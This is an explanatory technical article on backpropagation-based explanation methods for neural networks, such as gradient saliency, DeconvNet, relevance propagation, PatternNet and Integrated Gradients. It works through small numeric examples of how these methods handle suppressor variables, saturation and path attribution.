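# Backpropagation-based explanations of neural networks: do they recover how the input was encoded?

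## What a backward explanation is supposed to show

Backpropagation-based explanation methods explain a single decision of a neural network, which in most of the literature is an image classifier. They start at the network's output and send numbers back through the layers until every input value has a score. For an image, the result is usually a saliency map, a picture in which each pixel's brightness represents its score. The main methods date from 2009 to 2017 and were adopted quickly. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) mentions, among their users, one group that looks for evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and another that classifies whale sounds.

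A network can do well on a test by relying on an accidental pattern in the data, and its accuracy alone will not reveal this. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, name medicine and self-driving cars as fields where someone has to make sure that the model relies on the right features. A saliency map seems to show directly which features the model relies on, but whether it does depends on what its numbers mean.

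### The classifier and its gradient

A feed-forward classifier turns an image into class scores through a series of simple calculations. The image is represented as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. The network in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) takes about 150,000 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) and outputs 1,000 scores, one for each class of object. The layers in between consist of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights and adds up the products. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This cut-off is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Without it, each score would be a single weighted sum of the input numbers, however many layers the network had. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the right class tends to get the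 highest score.

The network's final scores are called logits. Most classifiers convert them into probabilities, but explanation methods generally explain the logit itself. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave a reason for this in a related setting: the probability of one class can go up merely because the scores of the others go down.

In the notation of Sixt and colleagues, $x$ is the input, $W_l$ is the matrix of weights of layer $l$, with one row for each neuron, and $h_l$ is the list of numbers that layer $l$ puts out. Then

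$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_l = [W_l h_{l-1}]^+, \qquad f(x) = W_n h_{n-1},$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ stands for the ReLU and $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$. (They write a ReLU on the last layer too; leaving it off allows negative logits, which real classifiers have.) Convolutional layers slide one small set of weights across the whole image, and they fit the same formula, because a convolution is itself a matrix multiplication.

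The gradient of a logit is a list as long as the input. Each entry gives the rate at which the logit changes when that one input value changes slightly. The chain rule of calculus turns this list into a product of matrices, one group for each layer:

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x} = W_1^T M_1 \, W_2^T M_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^T M_{n-1} \, W_n^T v_k .$$

The product is evaluated from right to left, starting with the vector $v_k$, which has a 1 at the class in question and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the transposed weight matrix $W_l^T$ passes each neuron's number back to that neuron's inputs in proportion to the weights. The mask $M_l$ keeps the numbers of neurons that were active on this image and sets the rest to zero, because a slight change in an inactive neuron's input does not change its output.

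A small example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and a logit for "cat". Before the ReLU, the first neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$ and the second computes $x_2 - x_1$. The logit is three times the first neuron's output plus twice the second's. On the input (2, 1), the first neuron outputs 1, the ReLU changes the second neuron's −1 to 0, and the logit is 3. The backward pass starts with 1 at the logit, and the logit's weights turn this into (3, 2) at the hidden layer. The ReLU mask changes the 2 to 0 because the second neuron is inactive, and the first neuron's weights turn the remaining 3 into (3, −3) at the inputs. Raising the first input by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.3, which matches the first input's value of 3 in the explanation.

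The image affects the gradient only through the masks, which mark the neurons that were active. The weights are the same for every image, and $v_k$ only specifies the class.

### One pass, many rules

A backward rule is the formula a method uses to compute the values at one layer from the values at the layer above. For the gradient, the rule is to apply the mask $M_l$ and then multiply by the transposed weights $W_l^T$. The other methods also work backward layer by layer, but they replace $W_l^T M_l$ with something else at some layers.

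Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, of Zeiler and Fergus matches the gradient everywhere except at the ReLUs, where it sets negative returning numbers to zero, whether or not the neuron was active. In the small network above, both returning numbers (3, 2) are positive, so both get through and the inputs receive (1, −1) instead of (3, −3). Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), lets a number through only if it is positive and the neuron was active. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes back shares of the logit instead of rates of change. PatternNet, which Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, keeps the gradient's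 backward pass but replaces the weights with directions estimated from data.

These methods are similar enough to share code. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that one common version of relevance propagation is an ordinary gradient calculation with a different slope substituted at each nonlinearity and the result multiplied by the input. It can therefore be run by overriding the slope in a few lines of code. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) used the same observation to build the software library described in *iNNvestigate neural networks!*, where a developer adds a method by writing only the parts that differ from a shared backward pass. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the deconvolutional methods as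 differing mainly in how they treat ReLU and convolutional layers.

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients leave the backward rule unchanged but average the results of many passes. SmoothGrad runs them on noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients runs them on steps between a baseline input (often a black image) and the actual one. In methods that apply a ReLU to the numbers being passed back, such as DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, the masks depend on those numbers. The pass still goes layer by layer, but as Sixt and colleagues point out, it is no longer a linear function of what is fed in at the top.

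### The premise and its origin

Treating the result of this algebra as an explanation requires a further assumption, which Kindermans and colleagues stated explicitly. The methods assume that "it is possible to propagate the condensed output signal back through the classifier" and thereby show "how the relevant signal was encoded in the input". If the network has detected a cat, the map should point to whatever in the picture the network treated as the cat. Kindermans and colleagues ascribed this assumption to gradient saliency maps, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation, relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, then set out to show that most of these methods fail to meet it even on a linear model.

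The aim goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, who wanted to know what the inner layers of a network respond to. They described DeconvNet as "showing what input pattern originally caused a given activation in the feature maps". A feature map is the grid of outputs that one set of convolutional weights produces as it slides over the image. To examine one activation, they set all the others in its layer to zero and projected it back to the pixels. Nine image patches that activated one fifth-layer feature map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map responded to the grass in the background. They also used such pictures to fix a network by giving its first layer smaller filters and a smaller step, and its accuracy improved.

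Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank pixels by their influence on a class score. For a linear score, they took the size of each pixel's weight as its importance. A deep network is nearly linear close to any given image, so the gradient can stand in for the weights. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) had already defined an explanation as a gradient, in that case of the class probability. A gradient measures only how the score responds to changes in the input, but Simonyan and colleagues also took it to indicate what the network had detected. They wrote of the most influential pixels: "One can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location in the image."

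"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" gives some evidence that sensitive pixels show where the object is. In a 2013 contest to locate objects, boxes derived from its saliency maps missed on 46.4% of test images, against 29.9% for the winner. The network had received no information about location in training, so the sensitive pixels must fall on the object fairly often. However, part of the accuracy came from a colour-segmentation step, which extended the mask from the most salient pixels to others of similar colour. A box around the object also doesn't show which pixels inside it the network used.

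Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, write that saliency "necessarily involves reversing the model's inference process in some manner". The reversal can't in general be exact, because a forward pass loses information at every ReLU and at every pooling step, where only the largest of several neighbouring values survives. Multiplying by a transposed matrix also doesn't undo multiplication by the original, except in special cases. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged this. DeconvNet puts values back in their places using "switches", a record of where each largest value stood, and they noted that the projection resembles a piece of the original image because the switches come from that image. Alber and colleagues, Kindermans among them, avoid the words "explaining" and "interpreting" for their library and use "analyzing" instead.

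### Function, signal and attribution

Much of the later disagreement is easier to follow if we ask what a given map shows. Kindermans and colleagues distinguish the *function*, the operation the model uses to extract its output from the input; the *signal*, the part of the input that the model detects; and the *attribution*, how much each part of the signal contributes to the output.

The gradient describes how a function's output changes with its input. Montavon and colleagues say that, for a network that detects cars, it can be used to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not "what makes this image a car?" Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investment example. Suppose that capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and that an investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05,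 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first investment contributed more to the final 115,000 dollars, at 105,000 dollars compared with 10,000 from the second.

The function and the signal can also differ, as in a two-pixel example that Kindermans and colleagues use. The first pixel holds a quantity that the model has to output, plus some glare, and the second holds only the same glare. The model subtracts the second pixel from the first. If the quantity is 0.5 and the glare is 2, the pixels are 2.5 and 2, and the output is 0.5. The gradient, (1, −1), describes the function perfectly but is wrong about the signal, which is (0.5, 0), because the second pixel holds none of the quantity. Kindermans and colleagues call the glare the distractor, meaning the part of the input that carries no information about the quantity and that the model has to cancel.

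Attribution is the least settled of these notions. A common method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives the two pixels 2.5 and −2. These add up to 0.5, the difference between this output and the output for a black image, so the division satisfies the property known as completeness. Kindermans and colleagues would divide up only the signal, which gives 0.5 and 0, and they blame the remaining entries for the noise in many heat maps. This division is also complete, so completeness cannot decide between the two. Multiplying the gradient by the input is still defensible, because the second pixel did reduce the total by 2. An attribution also means little unless one specifies what the input is compared with. More generally, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

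Brain-imaging researchers, who often train linear classifiers on scans, routinely distinguish between function and signal. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* (2026) uses the weights to identify the connections that help classification, but interprets them physiologically only after transforming them with the covariance of the input features.

The table sorts the main backward methods by the question that each claims to answer.

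| Method | Described in | Question it claims to answer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | Simonyan and colleagues | Which pixels influence the class score most? | Function |
| DeconvNet | Zeiler and Fergus | What in the input caused this activation? | Signal |
| Guided backpropagation | *Striving for Simplicity* | What do the higher layers represent? | Signal |
| PatternNet | Kindermans and colleagues | Which part of the input is the detected signal? | Signal |
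| Relevance propagation | Bach and colleagues | How much did each pixel contribute to the prediction? | Attribution |
| Integrated Gradients | Ancona and colleagues | How much did each input value add, relative to a baseline input? | Attribution |
| PatternAttribution | Kindermans and colleagues | How much did each part of the signal contribute? | Attribution |

Maps from different rows should differ, so a difference between them doesn't prove that either is wrong. Sarpong and Commey report a finding by Krishna and colleagues that, across six attribution methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be error, but some surely arises because the explanations address different questions.

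A black-box method changes the input, runs the network forward again and records how the output changes. It needs no backward pass and no access to weights or layers. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP are the best-known examples. Ancona and colleagues say such methods directly estimate a feature's effect, which a backward pass does not, but they are slow, taking up to hours for one image, while a backward method typically needs one pass in each direction. Zeiler and Fergus checked DeconvNet with a test of this kind, moving a grey square across an image. The activity of a feature map fell sharply when the square covered the region that DeconvNet had identified for it. In another of their images, the strongest fifth-layer feature was the text on a car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

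## Why the weights of a linear model do not show the signal

A linear model is the easiest test of the premise that a backward pass can show how the input encoded the signal. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with no hidden layers or ReLUs, so the backward pass loses nothing. The gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every input. Kindermans and colleagues argued that explanation methods should work reliably at least in this case, and tested them on the example of the two pixels and the glare.

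### The weights follow the distractor

In symbols, the two pixels are

$$x = y\,a_s + e\,a_d, \qquad a_s = (1, 0), \quad a_d = (1, 1),$$

where $y$ is the quantity that the model has to output and $e$ is the amount of glare. The vector $a_s$ is the pattern, the direction in which the input moves when $y$ changes, and $a_d$ is the direction in which the glare moves it. A weight vector $w$ recovers $y$ under any amount of glare if $w \cdot a_s = 1$ and $w \cdot a_d = 0$. The first condition makes the first weight 1, and the second condition then makes the other weight −1. Training arrives at the same weights, because the regression has only one best solution. Kindermans and colleagues call $w$ the filter, since it filters out the glare.

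For the earlier input (2.5, 2), where $y = 0.5$ and $e = 2$, gradient times input gives (2.5, −2). The second pixel's score is four times the output of 0.5 in magnitude, although that pixel's value alone gives no information about $y$.

A simple black-box method can set a pixel to zero and measure how the output changes, without a backward pass. Setting the second pixel to 0 raises the output from 0.5 to 2.5, a change of 2. Setting the first pixel to 0 instead lowers the output to −2, a change of 2.5. These changes match the sizes of the gradient-times-input scores, because removing a feature from a linear model removes exactly its weight times its value. The backward pass therefore can't be the cause of the second pixel's high score.

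The glare determines the second weight. If the glare is half as strong in the second pixel as in the first, so that $a_d = (1, 0.5)$, the model has to double the second pixel before subtracting it, and the weights become (1, −2). If the glare is twice as strong in the second pixel, they become (1, −0.5), and if it appears there with the opposite sign, they become (1, 1). The signal is in the first pixel in every case. The weights change because the weight vector has to be perpendicular to the distractor, so it rotates whenever the distractor rotates.

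Moving the signal has no such effect. With the glare fixed at (1, 1), the weights must lie along (1, −1), and only their sign and length can adapt. Suppose the quantity appears only in the second pixel, with its sign reversed, so that $a_s = (0, -1)$. The same weights (1, −1) still recover it. With $y = 0.5$ and a glare of 2.5, the input is again (2.5, 2) and the output is again 0.5, but the signal is now (0, −0.5) instead of (0.5, 0). No method that works only from the model and this one input can be right in both cases, whether it runs a backward pass or queries the model from outside. As Kindermans and colleagues conclude, the direction of the signal has to come from data.

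The weights do point along the signal when each pixel has only its own independent noise, because the model cannot use one pixel to cancel the noise in another. Such noise favours small weights, and the smallest weight vector that satisfies $w \cdot a_s = 1$ points along the signal. Real data usually contain both independent noise and disturbances that pixels share, such as glare. If the two pixels also carry independent noise with the same variance as the glare, the best second weight is half the size of the first, with the opposite sign. These weights are less misleading than (1, −1) but still do not show where the signal is.

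### From filter to pattern

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) addresses brain researchers who train linear classifiers on recordings from many channels, such as electrodes, and take large weights as evidence of where in the brain a process occurs. In its first example, which has the same structure as the two-pixel problem, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The paper points out that nonzero weights on both channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal. A channel that contains the signal can also get a small weight. A surgeon who relied on such weights might therefore cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

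In the second example, the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. Two classes of recordings have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and the same average in the second. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. On its own, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by combining them, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The same thing can happen with measurements at different times. A classifier that subtracts brain activity before a stimulus from activity after it puts a large weight on the earlier period, even though the stimulus had not yet occurred.

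Haufe and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing forward models from backward models (a term unrelated to backpropagation). A forward model describes how a hidden quantity produces the measurements. A backward model, such as a classifier, computes the quantity from the measurements. Only a forward model's parameters show where the signal is, but a formula can convert a linear backward model into a forward one.

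The formula follows from a single requirement. Let $\hat y = w^T x$ be the model's output, and write the input as

$$x = a\,\hat y + r,$$

where $a$ is the pattern to be found and the remainder $r$ has no correlation with the output. (All variables have their averages subtracted.) Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat y$ removes the remainder and leaves $\mathrm{cov}(x, \hat y) = a\,\mathrm{var}(\hat y)$. Because $\hat y$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, the left side equals $\mathrm{cov}(x)\,w$ and the variance equals $w^T \mathrm{cov}(x)\,w$, where $\mathrm{cov}(x)$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Therefore

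$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x)\,w}{w^T\,\mathrm{cov}(x)\,w}.$$

For the two pixels, let the quantity and the glare vary independently, with variances $\sigma_y^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{cov}(x)\,w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_e^2 & \sigma_e^2 \\ \sigma_e^2 & \sigma_e^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_y^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The denominator is also $\sigma_y^2$, so the pattern is (1, 0). Multiplying it by the output of 0.5 gives the signal, (0.5, 0). If the quantity is in the second pixel with its sign reversed, the covariance matrix changes but the weights don't, and the formula correctly gives (0, −1). The formula also works on the second brain-recording example. The covariance matrix of the pooled recordings has 3.27 and 0.15 on its diagonal and −0.30 off it. Multiplying it by the weights (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), so the uninformative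 channel gets a value of zero.

Each entry of the pattern is the slope from regressing one feature on the model's output, with the other features left out. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the pattern points in the same direction as the weights and the weights can be interpreted directly. Otherwise, converting the weights into the pattern requires a sample of the data as well as the model. In a typical use, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies this conversion to linear speech decoders to determine which areas of the cortex contributed to their decisions.

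The pattern describes the model and its data as a whole, so it is the same for every input. The formula also applies only to linear models, though PatternNet, PatternAttribution and PatternLocal extend the idea to non-linear models. PatternLocal comes from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025).

### Suppressor variables and the methods that highlight them

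Statisticians call a feature like the second pixel a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target, but a model uses it to cancel noise in other features. The literature on such variables goes back at least to a 1941 survey of methods for predicting success in work, school and marriage.

Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical example in *cc-Shapley*. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 130 after an intake of 20 suggests diabetes, because a healthy patient would have a reading of about 93. After an intake of 110, the same reading is unremarkable, because a healthy patient would have about 129. A good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes for the same glucose reading when the breakfast was large. As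 a result, Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features and which SHAP approximates, give carbohydrates a negative score. Someone who read that score as the effect of carbohydrates on diabetes would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tests how explanation methods handle suppressors, using 8 by 8 pixel images in which the location of the class information is known. The class signal is a blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class occupies the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covers the whole image. The upper right corner contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left corner. The researchers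 generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them, which reached near-perfect accuracy at the highest strength.

They then measured how well each method's scores separated the signal pixels from the rest. Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen other pixel, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across images and records the loss in accuracy, levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP, relevance propagation and the related deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well. The linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1 at the highest signal strength.

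The maps wrongly highlighted the upper right corner for the gradient, both tested versions of relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition, LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and Anchors, a black-box method that looks for a small set of decisive features. Relevance propagation and permutation importance gave that corner much higher scores than the lower left, where the signal appeared without the distractor. The problem was worse in a second experiment, which removed the signal from the lower left and so made the classifiers depend more on the suppressor.

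The pattern methods' high scores should be discounted somewhat. The benchmark counts a pixel as important if its entry in the signal pattern is nonzero, and the linear correction estimates exactly that pattern. The scores confirm that the estimate works on noisy data, but the choice of target determined in advance which method would do best. Wilming and colleagues also found that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, and that this map barely resembled the image it was supposed to explain. Among the single-image maps, those of the plain gradient ranked next after these two methods.

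A companion paper replaces the simulations with algebra. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider two features with correlated noise, of which only the first contains the class signal. If the noise has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best classifier's weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

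Any nonzero correlation gives the suppressor a nonzero weight. With a correlation of −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, its weight is more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the features with the highest scores would not help.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the score that each method gives the suppressor. The table applies the definitions of the main methods to the two-pixel input (2.5, 2), assuming that the quantity and the glare both average zero.

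| Method | Kind | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | Backward | 1 | −1 |
| Relevance propagation (basic rule) | Backward | 2.5 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients (black baseline) | Backward | 2.5 | −2 |
| Setting the pixel to zero | Black-box | 2.5 | −2 |
| SHAP (treating pixels as independent) | Black-box | 2.5 | −2 |
| LIME (up to a common factor) | Black-box | 1 | −1 |
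| Linear pattern | Uses data covariance | 1 | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | Backward, with data covariance | 0.5 | 0 |

Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that alters a decision, also involve the suppressor. If the decision depends on whether the output is positive, the nearest input on the boundary is (2.25, 2.25), so the explanation would be to change both pixels by the same amount.

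The table suggests that whether a method uses data matters more than whether it is backward or black-box. Wilming and colleagues make a similar observation, and two other methods that give the suppressor a score of zero are consistent with it. Both average the model's output over the inputs that occur together with a given value of one feature, which requires the data but not the weights. But using data is not sufficient. A version of SHAP that takes correlations into account still gives the suppressor a nonzero score, because it also measures what the second pixel adds once the first is known. If the first pixel is 2.5, learning that the glare was 2 changes the estimate of the quantity a great deal.

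It is uncertain how much suppressors distort explanations in practice. Wilming and colleagues say that the effect is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. *Feature salience* (2026) compared suppressors in images with other possible causes of high scores, including sharp edges, brightness and watermarks that the model had never seen in training. The explanation methods mostly highlighted visually conspicuous features, whether or not these carried information about the class. For photographs, conspicuous features may therefore cause more error than suppressors do.

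### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Researchers disagree about whether a high score for the second pixel is an error. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) require that a method give a feature a significant nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, which they call the statistical association property. This property is necessary for a useful explanation but does not fully define importance. Every method in the table except the last two violates it.

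Their argument starts from what people do with explanations. A doctor may check whether a model relies on medically sensible features. Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and that normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will correct for age, and a doctor who sees age highlighted may mistake it for a risk factor or reject a sound model. Similarly, a regulator who finds a nonzero weight on sex or race in a hiring model cannot tell from the weight alone whether the model is exploiting the attribute or subtracting its influence from other features so that the output no longer depends on it. Someone who wants to change an outcome can also go wrong, because altering a suppressor may change the prediction but leaves the disease or the loan default as likely as before.

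One reply is that the model uses the suppressor, so an account of the model ought to show it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their benchmark paper that finding the inputs that strongly influence the output can be useful for debugging. Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to know which features a model uses in order to prune the others. In the two-pixel model, pruning the second pixel would be a mistake because it would leave all the glare in the output. If the sensor for that pixel broke and always gave zero, the output would be wrong by the amount of the glare, and a map that showed only the first pixel would not help an engineer find the fault.

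Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature in such a case. If the glare increases from 2 to 3, both pixels rise by 1 and the output stays at 0.5. Over the data as they actually occur, the output is statistically independent of the second pixel. Changing that pixel affects the output only if the other is held fixed, which produces combinations that may never occur in the training data. Wilming and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that judge an explanation by deleting the features it highlights. Deleting a suppressor makes the model less accurate, so a method that highlights suppressors will pass such a test. The objection is good when the question concerns the model's ordinary operation, but it is much weaker for the broken sensor, where one pixel does change without the other.

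No method can satisfy both the statistical association property and the sensitivity axiom. Haufe and colleagues cite this axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, the inventors of Integrated Gradients. Its first part requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. The two-pixel model outputs 0.5 for the input (2.5, 2) and 2.5 for the baseline (2.5, 0), so the axiom requires a nonzero score for the second pixel, while the statistical association property requires a score of zero.

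The pattern violates the second part of the axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. Suppose we add a third pixel that holds an exact copy of the quantity. A model with weights (1, −1, 0) is still perfect and ignores the new pixel, but the pattern is (1, 0, 1). The correction highlights the third pixel because it contains the signal, even though it has no effect on the output. An engineer who took the pattern as a description of the model would therefore be mistaken, like the doctor who took the weights as a description of the disease.

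The gradient and its relatives show which inputs the output depends on when the others stay fixed. The statistical association property concerns which inputs carry information about the target. The premise behind backward explanations also concerns this information, and the critics are right that weights and gradients cannot identify it without data. Their results do not count against a gradient map used only to describe the function. For users who want to know which informative features the model relies on, Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only those features that a conventional method highlights and that are also associated with the target. In the three-pixel example, only the first pixel remains.

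Even as an answer to the second question, testing one feature at a time can miss features that are informative only in combination. Suppose two independent, fair coin flips each count as +1 or −1, and the target is their product. Each flip alone is statistically independent of the target, but together they determine it, so the statistical association property would rule out both. Martin and Haufe concede from a similar example that a complete method has to consider features jointly. The benchmark paper had already noted a related difficulty with photographs, where objects of every class can appear in the same place and the information lies in how pixels combine.

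Martin and Haufe propose a modified Shapley value to deal with both problems. It measures what a feature adds once the values of other features have been set by intervention, rather than merely observed as in the ordinary version. Observing a high glucose reading makes breakfast informative about diabetes, because either could explain the reading. Forcing the reading to a value cuts its connection to both causes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The two coin flips keep their importance, because setting one still leaves the other to determine the product. Calculating these scores requires knowing which variables cause which. That may be feasible for a handful of clinical measurements, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for the pixels of a photograph.

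## What the gradient measures in a deep network

A linear model applies the same weights to every input, but the weights that describe a ReLU network depend on the input. On a given image, some neurons are active and the rest output zero, which makes the network equivalent to a single linear function. The same function applies throughout the surrounding region of input space where exactly the same neurons are active. At the region's boundary, some neuron switches on or off, and a different linear function applies.

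The small network from the first section computes its "cat" logit as $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. It has two regions, which meet where the inputs are equal. On the input (2, 1) the logit is 3 and the gradient is (3, −3). If the second input rises from 1 to 1.5, the gradient predicts a logit of 1.5, which is correct. If it rises to 3, the gradient predicts −3, but the logit is 2 because the gradient beyond the boundary is (−2, 2). The gradient at (2, 1) doesn't show how far away the boundary is or what happens on the other side.

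When people ask why a network reports a cat, they usually have in mind a larger change than the gradient measures, such as removing the cat. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) traces the use of gradients as explanations to Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function by a linear one, and notes that real networks are usually too complex for the approximation to hold.

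### Saturation

The gap between small and large changes is widest where a function has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

(The constants are biases, which neurons in real networks add to their weighted sums.) The output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises with a slope of 1 until $x = 1$, and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$, the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0, even though changing the input from 2 to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it is wrong as an account of what the input contributed, and it violates the first part of the sensitivity axiom.

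*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a version with two inputs, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, at the point (1, 1). Either input is enough to bring the output to 1, so the output falls only if both are removed. A network that needs only one ear to recognise a cat would behave this way when both ears are visible. The gradient is zero for both inputs, and a black-box method that removes one feature at a time would also assign zero importance to both.

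Thresholds cause the opposite error. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. As the input rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the gradient times the input jumps from 0 to 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01. The bias of −10 accounts for the difference, but a saliency map omits it because the map scores only input pixels.

### Averaging the slope along a path

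Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues propose as the remedy, replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the way there. The user chooses a baseline input $x'$, and the method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The score of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha .$$

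In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

The agreement is no accident. Integrating a function's slope along a path always recovers the total change in the function, so the scores satisfy completeness:

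$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

In practice, a program averages the gradient over a number of evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the sum and add points if it is too far from that total.

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass. It first runs the network on the baseline and records every neuron's output. In the backward pass, its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the ReLU's own input. In the example, $1 - x$ goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is $-1/-2 = 0.5$. The weights on either side of the ReLU are both −1, so the signal that reaches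 the input is again 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1. In the example with two inputs, both methods give each input 0.5. At the threshold of 10, the Rescale rule gives 0.01, with no jump.

Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT averages the slope at each ReLU separately, while Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network. The results generally differ because a product of averages is not the average of the product. In their experiments the approximation was usually good, but it was poor in recurrent networks that multiply signals together, where DeepLIFT did not even satisfy completeness.

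Sundararajan and colleagues object to this shortcut because its result can depend on how a network computes a function. Take

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

These two networks have the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, while the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues require equal scores for equal functions, a property they call implementation invariance, because training may arrive at either network by chance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that scores might otherwise carry information about the architecture. Such information is a defect for someone who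 wants to know how the output depends on the input, but someone studying the intermediate steps of a calculation might reasonably want the scores to differ when those steps do.

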